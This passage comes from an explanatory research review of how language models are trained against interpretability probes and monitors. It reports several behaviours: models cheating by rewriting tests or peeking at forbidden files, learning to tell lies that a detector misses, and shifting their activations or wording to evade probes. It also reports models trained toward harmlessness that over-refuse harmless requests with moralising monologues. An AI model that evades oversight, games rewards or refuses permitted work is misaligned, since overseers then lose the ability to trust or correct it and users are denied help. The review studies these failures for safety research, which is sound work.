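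The penalty was probably too weak to change much. The slope of a probability *p* with respect to the probe's score is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25 and approaches zero when the probe is confident. By contrast, the hinge loss has a slope of 1 for every token above its margin. Training also rewarded Gemma for continuing to predict the toxic comments, so most of the training signal was unrelated to the probe.

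In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz used the probe only to choose training data, so no gradient passed through it. The model wrote five replies to each prompt, and they then used DPO to train it to prefer the reply with the lowest probe score over the one with the highest. For comparison, they also chose pairs with an ordinary text classifier instead of the probe.

| Pairs chosen by | Toxic replies | AUROC of probes used in training | AUROC of new probes |
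|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.992 |

All three versions reduced toxicity from its starting level of 23%, and the probes used in training remained accurate. The low figure for the text classifier is surprising. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs by probe score rewards the model for keeping the features the probe reads. But in either case DPO trains only on the chosen texts, and the model never receives the probe's scores. The gap may be partly noise, given one seed and few toxic replies left to detect.

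## Using a probe's score only as a reward

Developers can also train a model on a probe's score without sending a gradient through the probe. In reinforcement learning, they can use the score as a fixed number that makes an answer more or less likely. The original probe tends to stay much more accurate than when the gradient passes through it, but its accuracy can still fall, and the model can learn to write text that the probe misjudges.

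### Two ways to lower an average score

Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes the answer y, and let s(y) be the probe's score for that answer, which is high when the probe detects an unwanted concept Z. The average score is Σ p(y)s(y). By the product rule, a small change to the weights changes this average by about

Σ s(y)Δp(y) + Σ p(y)Δs(y).

The left-hand sum comes from changes in what the model writes, and the right-hand sum comes from changes in the activations X, which can alter an answer's score even if the model writes that answer just as often.

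Suppose a model gives harmful answers 60% of the time, and the probe scores harmful answers 2 and harmless answers −2. The average score is 0.4. If training reduces the share of harmful answers to 50%, the average falls to 0. If training instead shifts the activations so that harmful answers score 1, the average falls further, to −0.2, but the model still gives harmful answers 60% of the time.

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the left-hand sum. It can't evaluate every possible answer, so it samples some and estimates the sum's gradient by averaging s(y)∇log p(y), which works because ∇p(y) = p(y)∇log p(y). This treats s(y) as a constant. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* splits the gradient of a probe penalty into the same two terms and notes that Libon and colleagues' method includes the term for changing activations.

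The activations can still change when that term is left out. The same weights determine a model's activations and its output, so an update that makes low-scoring answers more likely can also lower the probe's score on unchanged text. For example, if low-scoring answers share some internal feature, training may strengthen that feature on all inputs.

### What a frozen copy adds

A developer can run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The trained model writes the text, the copy processes it, and the probe scores the copy's activations. A given text then always gets the same score, so Δs(y) is zero and the trained model gains nothing by changing its own activations. This requires keeping a second model in memory and running an extra pass over every answer.

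The model can still learn to produce wording that the probe misjudges. Freezing the copy also doesn't guarantee that the original probe will work on the trained model, whose activations can drift as in ordinary fine-tuning. The copy receives only the text, so if the trained model learns a fact that the copy hasn't learned and then lies about it, the copy's activations may show nothing unusual. In this respect, a probe on a frozen copy is like the fifth level of monitoring, in which a separate model evaluates the output.

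### Rewarding corrections of false claims

In February 2026, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this method to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model presents as fact. They worked at Goodfire and trained Gemma-3-12B-IT on questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled the claims in Gemma's answers, and the researchers trained four probes to reproduce its judgments. The system works as follows:

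1. A localisation probe marks each stretch of text that makes a checkable claim.
2. A classification probe estimates whether the claim is false. On held-out data it had an AUROC of 0.94.
3. If that score is high, the model considers the claim in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response.
4. One reward probe grades retractions and another grades corrections, both using the frozen original model's activations.

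Only the last two probes supply rewards. The full reward multiplies their score by the original Gemma's ratings for legibility and staying on topic, which makes it harder to earn a high reward with strange text. Because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, the researchers steered training toward a mix of 60% corrections and 40% retractions. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini check every response would have cost an estimated $344,000.

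The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims when it wrote without help. Another 35 came from inserting corrections and retractions into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later mistakes less likely. The other 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. For each flagged claim, the system also sampled 32 responses and used the reward probes to select one.

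Much of the improvement didn't need training. The untrained model, with the probes and inserted corrections, reduced errors about as much as the trained system did without inserted corrections, which was 31%. Training did have some effect on the model's own writing. The trained model still made about 63 checkable claims per answer, so it had not lowered its error count by saying less. Its scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the system may have learned some of Gemini's errors, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

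The researchers then tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 responses, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. The share of successful corrections and retractions was essentially the same, so a developer doesn't have to keep both models running. But the result comes from one seed, and the test only measures whether the probes can pick a good response from a set, so it would not reveal a uniform shift in the scores.

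Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* announcement concludes from this that changing behavior is far easier than changing representations. The experiment can't establish that, because the trained model wasn't rewarded for changing its representations. It does suggest that writing good corrections was easier than finding text that the probes scored too highly. Goodfire calls the transfer result "only a first data point", and Prasad and colleagues say further optimization might reverse it. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the approach, which it presents as the first demonstration of its plan to guide training with interpretability.

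### Peeking at the answer

The Countdown experiments by Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, compare rewards with and without a gradient through the score. Qwen3.5-9B had to read some numbers from a file and combine them into an arithmetic expression that equalled a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target, and it prohibited opening a second file that contained the exact number. The model could also find the target honestly, because it was always the lowest number in the range. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 on the first attempt and 0.9 on the second, so knowing the target in advance could increase the model's reward.

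The researchers trained the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts that opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, leaving no honest solutions.

The penalty was based on each attempt's highest probe score across tokens at layer 19. The researchers compared this score with those of the other attempts in the group and subtracted a multiple of the result from the reward. Two versions scored the current model's activations, one with a gradient through the score and one without, and a third used a frozen scorer. All three suppressed peeking within about ten updates, and honest solving ended at 96–98%. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference. These results are averages over three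 seeds.

The original probe lost much more accuracy when training used a gradient through its score. To test the probe, the researchers took held-out attempts by the original model and ran them through each trained model. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the probe's accuracy on attempts with peeking and its accuracy on attempts without. Guessing gives 0.5. After 150 updates, balanced accuracy had fallen from 0.98 to 0.57 with a gradient through the score, and to between 0.87 and 0.90 for the other variants. A refitted linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

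Removing the gradient prevented most but not all of the damage. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, so some of each drop could reflect a general shift in scores rather than a poorer ranking. The refitted probe's direction suggests that the encoding changed more when the gradient was present. Its cosine similarity to the original probe's direction was 0.53 with the gradient and 0.65 to 0.75 in the other models.

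Freezing the scorer did not clearly benefit the original probe here, but the model trained with the frozen scorer behaved better on a new task, a set of 512 chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file. The original model peeked at the file in 30% of episodes and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on Countdown, it peeked in 99%. All the models trained with a probe penalty peeked in at most 0.4% of episodes, but the one trained with the frozen scorer solved 71% honestly, compared with 48–60% for the others. The frozen scorer was also a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, with its own concept direction, so its advantage may have come from its size rather than freezing.

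Countdown was also an easy case for a penalty because the model could earn full reward without peeking. Once it stopped peeking, it had little to gain from a lower probe score. The penalty even disappeared when all attempts in a group earned the same task reward.

### Rewards for harmless answers

In their harmfulness experiments, Fel and colleagues used the probe's score as the entire reward, with a penalty on divergence from the original model to limit other changes. They computed a difference-of-means direction between harmful and safe answers on a frozen copy of the model, and penalized each token by the harm score of the text from that token onward, giving later tokens less weight. They compared this reward with Libon and colleagues' method, which sends a gradient through the probe.

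The table gives harmfulness on JailbreakBench, the share of harmless requests answered (from a set not used to choose checkpoints), and the AUROC of the original probe.

| Model and training | Harmfulness | Harmless requests answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 0.70 | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B, gradient through probe | 0.16 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B, reward from frozen copy | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |
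| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 0.71 | 89% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient through probe | 0.19 | 86% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B, reward from frozen copy | 0.01 | 81% | 0.85 |

The reward nearly eliminated harmful answers and did little damage to the original probe, but the models also answered fewer harmless requests. Mistral stopped answering about a quarter of the harmless requests it used to answer. The 80% minimum for choosing checkpoints did not prevent this, because it applied to a separate set of requests. Each configuration was run with only one seed.

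The probe seems to have been protected by the missing gradient rather than by the frozen copy. When the researchers recomputed the direction on the current model after each update and used it as a reward, the original probe's AUROC was again 0.84 on Mistral and 0.85 on Llama. It was 0.84 to 0.86 when they used Libon and colleagues' kind of probe as a reward, without the gradient.

The choice between a linear probe and a difference of means mattered more for behavior. With prefilled answers, models trained with the difference of means as the reward had harmfulness scores of 0.04 and 0.02, while those trained with linear probes scored at least 0.31. Fel and colleagues argue that a probe's direction is good for detecting harmfulness, but that the difference of means better tracks what the model adds to its activations when it writes something harmful. Penalties based on only the next 1 to 10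 tokens worked best, perhaps because longer ones also penalized the harmless words at the start of an answer.

Over long runs, the frozen copy kept the probe accurate, but the answers became less useful. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, the original probe still had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86 respectively, and harmfulness was still about 0.01. However, replies to harmful requests had grown to the maximum length and consisted of moralising monologues or strings of refusal phrases. When asked for a defamatory article about a president, Mistral said it was not a lawyer and condemned illegal activity at length. Mistral answered only 40% of harmless requests, and Llama answered 58%. The probe results and harmfulness scores both still looked good, so a developer would have had to read the answers or test helpfulness to notice the problem.

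### Probe penalties that failed

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) got less favorable results in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B to solve programming problems with GRPO, using ten seeds per setting. The model could cheat by writing its own version of the function that tested its code. They subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a probe on the current model flagged an answer, with no gradient through the probe's score. Most runs still ended in cheating, and the models solved slightly fewer problems than before training.

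The rewards help explain why. Code that ran earned 0.5, passing the tests added 3, and a flag from the probe subtracted 3. Around the time cheating began to rise sharply, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. With a 10% false-alarm rate, an honest attempt was therefore worth about 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. A successful cheat was worth 3.5 minus 3 times the chance of being caught. With a monitor that caught 90% of cheats, a successful cheat would have been worth 0.8, less than an honest attempt. But this probe caught only 51% on labelled examples from the same task, so a successful cheat was worth about 1.97, more than an honest attempt, even before the model had adapted to the probe.

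Wong and colleagues separated two ways the probe failed. They ran the trained model's answers through the original model to see whether the probe would have missed them anyway. They also measured how much lower the probe scored the same answers on the trained model's activations. In the probe-penalty runs, the model first learned to cheat in ways that the probe already missed. The activations drifted only after cheating had become common, which lowered the probe's scores by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model would have removed any reward for this drift, but not for the earlier cheating.

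Most of the drift was at layer 22, which the probe used, with some at layer 18. Scores from probes at layer 9 barely changed, and those at layers 27 and 35 rose slightly. This suggests that the penalty caused the drift, since a general side effect of training would probably have affected the later layers the same way.

These findings seem to conflict with the Countdown results, where a probe on the current model kept most of its accuracy without a gradient. One likely reason is that the Countdown penalty quickly eliminated peeking, while the coding penalty continued to affect training for hundreds of steps. Another run by Wong and colleagues supports this explanation. They set the probe's threshold so low that it at first flagged about 60% of answers, although the model never cheated. Training gradually reduced these false alarms to almost none. But the share of cheating answers the probe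 caught on a test set also fell from 89% to 48%, and a developer could not have detected this decline from the model's behavior alone.

The researchers trained a better probe on cheating answers from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the same seeds, cheating never became established and the activations did not drift. With new seeds, the probe still suppressed cheating, but its scores drifted by 0.32. Simulated monitors with random errors did at least as well as the real probe, even when they were right only 70% of the time. Random errors offer no pattern for the model to exploit, so a probe's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work as a penalty.

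Simpler probes had another weakness. In early experiments, Wong and colleagues used linear probes that averaged over the tokens or read only the last one, and training easily defeated them as answers grew longer. With an averaging probe, extra low-scoring tokens lower the score. If 10 tokens score 5 and 90 score −1, the average is −0.4, but adding 300 more tokens that score −1 lowers it to −0.85. A frozen copy doesn't prevent this, because the answer itself has changed. They switched to a probe that weights the most relevant tokens, and the failures described above occurred with that stronger design.

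They also tried dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. This stopped the probe's scores from drifting, but cheating still spread through answers the probe missed. Even dropping every answer that actually cheated failed in 4 of 10 runs. The training data still included answers that replaced the test function but also solved the problem correctly, so the model kept learning to replace it. On Countdown, dropping the attempts that peeked prevented peeking in only one of three seeds. Dropping a bad answer prevents training from rewarding it but doesn't make it less likely than the alternatives.

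Stronger penalties reduced cheating but tended to cause more drift. With a penalty proportional to the score and twice as large as the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers, such as a program that returned its input unchanged.

Wong and colleagues' biography task is closer to *Features as Rewards*. The model wrote short biographies and earned extra reward for detail, which encouraged it to invent facts. A penalty from a hallucination probe did not reduce the inventions at first, and a redesigned probe reduced them by only 9 percentage points. The redesigned probe detected 68% of hallucinated answers in a test set but only about 30% of those that appeared during training. The probe probably explains part of the difference between the two papers' results. *Features as Rewards* trained its probe on Gemma's own answers to similar questions, while Wong and colleagues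 used an existing dataset of hallucinations. The biography task also rewarded unsupported detail.

In a third task, the model gave medical advice and earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The first version of the probe penalty had no effect. Dropping flagged answers, using easier questions and lowering the probe's threshold together reduced wrongful agreement by 22 points, to about the level of a model that earned no credit for agreeing. At that threshold, the probe also flagged nearly half of the acceptable answers in a test set. This may be tolerable in training, where a false alarm wastes only one sample, but it would make the probe a poor monitor in deployment.

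### Honesty or undetected lies

Training can reward undetected lies even when the model never receives a probe's score. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a detector used only to help people label training data. They built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 5% of the examples.

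Cundy and Gleave then simulated labellers who preferred lies unless the detector caught them. An undetected lie was worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The labellers chose between a lie and a truthful answer at random, with odds that depended on the difference in value, so they chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train Llama with GRPO. In other runs, they trained Llama directly on the same choices with DPO.

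With GRPO, the rate of lying changed abruptly with the detector's accuracy. The trained model lied in more than 85% of its answers when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, but in only 8% when it caught 95%. With DPO, the model lied in fewer than 25% of its answers for realistic detectors, and the rate rose gradually as the detector got worse.

If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t, which is less than the reward of 1 for the truth whenever *t* is above one third. At a catch rate of 57%, the average reward for a lie was only 0.29, yet the model trained with GRPO lied in 93% of its answers. It must have learned to write the kinds of lies that the detector missed. It could learn this because GRPO lets the model try out its own answers and learn which ones score well. DPO gives it only one fixed pair for each question, which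 makes it much harder to work out what gets past the detector. This fits Wehner and Fritz's finding that probes stayed accurate when they were used only to choose pairs for DPO.

Cundy and Gleave ran the detector on the original model's activations throughout, which has the same effect as using a frozen copy, so changes in the trained model's activations can't explain the undetected lies. Penalizing the model for diverging from the original helped more. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, strengthening this penalty brought the lying rate toward zero, but with a weak penalty, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies. At the weakest penalty, every answer followed the same template, opening with a phrase about responding with caution. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

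Even then, many of the lies the detector missed scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

The study used one dataset, at least two seeds for each setting, and labellers who preferred lies by design, so the 70% figure probably won't carry over to other tasks. Tests on Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters showed no clear effect of size. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to have more accurate detectors but also to need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses. They don't know which effect would be stronger.

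## The argument that an adapting model defeats any fixed monitor

Training can lower a probe's score by improving the model's behavior, or by changing the activations or text that the probe reads. A common argument holds that training will spoil the reading and leave the behavior in place, whichever probe the developer chooses. It has four premises:

1. Training still rewards the unwanted behavior, or the information behind it.
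2. The monitor responds to only some differences in activations.
3. Some change to the model lowers the monitor's score and keeps the behavior.
4. Training reaches that change before it changes the behavior.

If all four are true, the monitor will indicate that a behavior has gone when it hasn't.

A proof can sometimes settle whether an evasive change exists. In a two-layer linear network, for example, changing both layers together can reverse the direction a probe uses without changing any prediction. But such a proof covers every possible update, including many that training would never make. How much training rewards the unwanted behavior, and which change it produces first, vary between training runs, so researchers have to measure them.

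### Whether the unwanted behavior still pays

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discusses this premise in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Gradient descent generally learns whichever solution is easiest. If a model can do well on its task only by breaking an intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. If the model can also do well by behaving acceptably, breaking the intervention only has to be harder than learning the acceptable solution, which Nanda calls a much lower bar.

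One rough measure of the pressure to evade a monitor is the reward for an undetected violation minus the reward for an acceptable attempt. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, this difference was about 2.25 around the time cheating increased sharply, and the probe penalty mostly failed. On Countdown, where the penalty worked, the difference disappeared once the model had learned the honest method. The two studies also used different models, probes and penalties, so a cleaner test would vary only the difference in reward.

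The acceptable solution also has to be easy enough to find. The honest method earned just as much reward, but without a penalty the Countdown model soon cheated every time, presumably because it found the forbidden file first.

Sycophancy is another unwanted behavior that the model did not need. Fel and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This training normally makes the model more likely to change its answer when a user objects, although a language model judge flagged fewer than 1% of the pairs for sycophancy. They kept this tendency at its earlier level, and preserved the other gains from training, by penalizing the model's reliance on a sycophancy direction. The direction had a cosine similarity below 0.1 with the average difference between preferred and rejected answers, so the model could learn the preferences largely without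 it. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

Rewarding a model for encoding information about Z is different from rewarding the unwanted behavior, and it can help a monitor. Fel and colleagues point out that a model has to recognize that a request is harmful to refuse it. Training that rewards such refusals therefore favors keeping harmfulness represented somewhere in the activations.

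For large training runs, this premise is usually an assumption, but a reasonable one. Fel and colleagues note that training environments are rarely specific enough to rule out every unintended solution, so some violations probably do increase reward.

### What a monitor can miss

A linear probe's score doesn't change when activations move perpendicular to its weight vector. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, they can move in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the score. Sixteen linear probes at the same layer still leave at least 4,080 such directions. A nonlinear probe's score also barely changes when activations move a small distance perpendicular to the score's gradient.

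A fixed probe misses most differences in activations, but many of those differences may have nothing to do with Z, and a developer who can refit the probe isn't limited to its original direction. Training would have to achieve linear guardedness to defeat every newly fitted linear probe, as measured by convex losses, and would have to make the activations independent of Z to defeat every possible probe, including nonlinear ones.

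The argument extends only so far beyond fixed monitors. If one layer's activations fully determine whether the model gives a harmful answer, a sufficiently powerful monitor with enough correct labels could learn to predict harmful answers from them. Fel and colleagues argue similarly that if a probe with more capacity than their image classifier's readout cannot find the background in the last layer, the readout can't use it either.

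The reasoning is less reassuring for deception, because later layers may not need to represent whether a false sentence is a lie or an honest mistake. They need enough information to write the sentence, but the same sentence could be either.

Measurements on the language models tested so far suggest that refitting the monitor works. The clearest examples of a nonlinear code came from a toy network and an image model. Fel and colleagues found a suitable monitor for each form of circumvention they studied, but they do not claim their list is complete. A model might spread a concept over several layers or tokens, or encode it in interactions among many features.

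### What an evasive change must preserve

Researchers have shown that models and inputs optimized against activation monitors can evade some of those monitors while the unwanted behavior persists. The size of the change needed to evade a probe depends partly on how closely the probe's direction matches the direction that produces the behavior.

Suppose the later layers are fixed, and the behavior depends only on the activation's component along a unit vector *u*. The probe's weight vector *w* also has length 1. To lower the score by *t* without affecting the behavior, a change Δ must satisfy

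*w*·Δ = −*t* and *u*·Δ = 0.

If *c* is the cosine similarity between *u* and *w*, the shortest such change has length *t*/√(1 − *c*²). Lowering the score by 2 takes a change of length 2 if the directions are perpendicular, 4.6 if *c* is 0.9 and 14.2 if *c* is 0.99. If the directions are identical, no such change exists. If activations also had to stay within 3 units of their starting points, lowering the score by 2 would be impossible once *c* exceeded about 0.75.

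Real training usually weakens both protections. The later layers can change too, and may learn to produce the behavior from a different direction. Developers often use a KL penalty to keep a model near its starting point, but the penalty limits changes in word probabilities, not activations. If an update changes the activations and adjusts the later layers to match, the output can stay the same, which leaves the penalty at zero. Libon and colleagues' method used a KL penalty on ordinary requests, and the original harmfulness probe still failed when Fel and colleagues tested the method.

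A KL penalty is better suited to preventing evasion through text, because unusual wording changes the model's word probabilities. That may be why a stronger penalty reduced lying in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, where the detector always used the original model's activations.

It is harder to establish how much a language model relies on the encoding that a probe reads. Dingeto's experiment suggests that this reliance matters, because an encoding that barely affected the model's behavior became much harder to read once ordinary training resumed. For most deployed probes, it is still an assumption that such reliance offers any protection.

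### Which change training reaches first

Libon and colleagues found that when a gradient passes through a fixed probe, training can lower the probe's scores within a few steps while the monitored behavior continues. This is strong evidence for the argument's last premise under that kind of training.

Continuously updating the probe changed the model's behavior but did not keep the original probe reliable. The argument does not account for the possibility that a model can improve while the original probe becomes much less reliable.

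If the score is only a reward, the gradient has no term that directly changes the activations for a given text. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, makes a similar distinction. Byrnes argues that the danger is greatest when training can directly change the representations that an interpretability tool reads. The essay proposes a system modelled loosely on the brain, with separate components for beliefs and desires. The tool would read the beliefs, and the resulting reward would directly update only the desires.

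Language models have no such separation, and Byrnes thinks that straightforwardly training them on interpretability signals is almost certainly a bad idea. Removing the gradient through the score helps, but the same weights still produce both the activations and the text.

Byrnes later added a note that reward alone can cause evasion. Suppose a model already has one deceptive plan that sets off the alarm and another that doesn't. If the model happens to try the undetected plan, training makes that plan more likely, even though the reward didn't create it.

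Adding an honest plan to Byrnes's example shows why the relative rewards matter. Suppose the model initially chooses detected deception 89.9% of the time, undetected deception 0.1% and honesty 10%. Each update multiplies a plan's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. If honesty and undetected deception earn the same reward, honesty stays 100 times as common, so undetected deception makes up about 1% of answers once detected deception has disappeared. But if the factor for undetected deception is 10% larger than the factor for honesty, undetected deception becomes more common than honesty after 49 updates.

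Real training also can't reward a plan until the model samples it, so a very rare plan may never become common. But models have sometimes found undetected violations easily, as they did in the experiments by Wong and colleagues and by Cundy and Gleave.

A commenter on Nanda's essay expects reward-based training to be worse than using a gradient, because it would teach evasion that works against many probes, whereas a gradient through one probe would mostly break that probe. Fel and colleagues' results are evidence against the claim about gradients, since training through a probe at one layer also damaged the original probes at many other layers. The claim about rewards is plausible for evasive text, since every probe would be applied to the same text, but testing it would require comparing several probes on the same task.

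### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Training on a probe's score could improve behavior and still not be worthwhile if it leaves developers without a reliable way to check the model. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues against training on interpretability signals. Libon and colleagues call this view categorical and present their results as evidence against it. Byrnes quotes an earlier warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

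The best-known evidence for this argument comes from a monitor that reads text. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and continued to cheat. This supports the concern that rewards can teach a model to write evasive text, but because no gradient passed through the monitor, it does not show how activations respond to a gradient through a probe.

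Another commenter on Nanda's essay explains why activations might need special protection. If developers train only on a model's behavior, they can still check its written reasoning, and then its activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behavior disappears, they may have nothing left to check. The commenter also worries that AI companies will adopt any useful method unless somebody has already shown that it hides misbehavior.

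Nanda replies to the general case for a ban by pointing out that all training optimises some imperfect measure of what developers want. Most people in the field accept training on outputs and object to training on written reasoning, but Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs and forbid it on activations. Whether to treat them differently is an empirical question. Activations may also help with requirements that are hard to specify from outputs alone, such as that a model shouldn't behave well only because it detected a test. Nanda doesn't know whether using these methods on frontier models would do more good than harm, and argues that this uncertainty is a reason for research.

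Experiments since Nanda's February 2026 essay have answered some of its questions, at least for small models. After a model was trained against a fixed probe, researchers could still fit a new one, and probes usually kept working longer when no gradient passed through their scores. It is not yet known whether such training also breaks activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

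Nanda was more worried about probes that developers refit regularly during training. Refitting puts pressure on the model's activations to become unreadable to any probe of that kind, and Nanda expects that they eventually will. A commenter objected that if a concept has moved to one new linear direction, it may simply move to another after the next refit. In Fel and colleagues' toy network, frequently refitting an eraser led to a nonlinear code, which shows that Nanda's concern is possible. In their language models, however, new linear probes still worked whether or not the training probe had been refitted. The toy network needed Z for its task, while the language models could satisfy the probe by writing something harmless. Longer training could still produce the failure Nanda expects.

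In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Goodfire co-founder Tom McGrath accepts part of the argument against fixed monitors. He says that simple ways of training through a probe teach models to fool it. Removing a concept's direction from the gradient also fails eventually if the data requires the concept. But McGrath argues that some other methods avoid this problem, and reports that rewards from a probe on a frozen copy of the model kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. Goodfire's published tests do not rule out failure under longer or stronger optimization.

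Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, agree that circumvention happens but argue that it follows patterns researchers can study and detect. They also point out that avoiding interpretability signals in training does not guarantee that a model stays monitorable, since ordinary reinforcement learning, for example, gives models no incentive to keep their reasoning readable. They leave open whether their mostly favorable results will hold for frontier models and much longer training.

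Nanda and a commenter also disagreed about how soon this would matter. Nanda thought such methods would not be used in the near future because they would be difficult to add to the complex software used to train frontier models. The commenter thought the changes would take a few days at most.

### Probes kept out of training

Developers could compromise by training on some probes and reserving others for evaluation. McGrath proposes a broader version that uses different interpretability methods for the two jobs. Methods used during training must take little compute because they run constantly. A final test happens much less often, so it could use methods that take more compute, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate a model at length. McGrath calls all such proposals hypothetical and says they need extensive testing. If the methods rely on the same assumptions about how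 models represent concepts, one change to the activations could defeat them all.

Keeping a probe out of the training loss does not make it independent. Fel and colleagues used only layer 19 in their training loss, yet held-out probes at other layers failed. Wong and colleagues used the probe score only as a reward, and probes at several other layers changed little. Before relying on a held-out monitor, developers would need to train against a different monitor and measure how well the held-out one detects the misbehavior that remains.

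Another objection is that choosing models by their held-out scores also favors models that evade those probes. How strongly it does so depends on what developers do after a model fails. Suppose half of all training runs produce a good model, which always passes the held-out test, and the rest produce a bad model, which passes 10% of the time. A developer who discards each failure and starts an independent run will end up with a bad model about 9% of the time, however many runs it takes. If training on the probe itself made every bad model pass without making any more models good, the developer would end up with a bad model 50% of the time.

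The test is much less reassuring when good models are rare. If only 1% of runs produce a good model, a model that passes is bad 91% of the time, even though no training has optimised against the probe.

After a failure, developers also tend to adjust the training before repeating it. They may alter the data or rewards and keep whatever lowers the score. Some of these changes will improve the model, but others may only make bad behavior harder to detect. Fel and colleagues note that developers already apply this kind of indirect pressure when they change rewards or other settings in response to the hacks they observe.

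Adjusting a model after pass-or-fail tests puts much weaker pressure on it than training it with a gradient through the probe. Each result provides at most one bit of information, so 20 rounds of testing and adjustment provide at most 20 bits. The gradient can supply a separate adjustment for every trainable weight at every step.

Picking the best score from many checkpoints can still be misleading. If 100 equally bad checkpoints differ only by random errors in their scores, the lowest score will be about 2.5 standard deviations below the average. A fresh test can expose this luck. Libon and colleagues ran such a test for behavior, choosing harmlessness checkpoints with one set of prompts and testing them on another. Developers could use one held-out probe to choose a checkpoint and a different one for the final check, though any change they made after that check would put optimization pressure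 on the second probe too.
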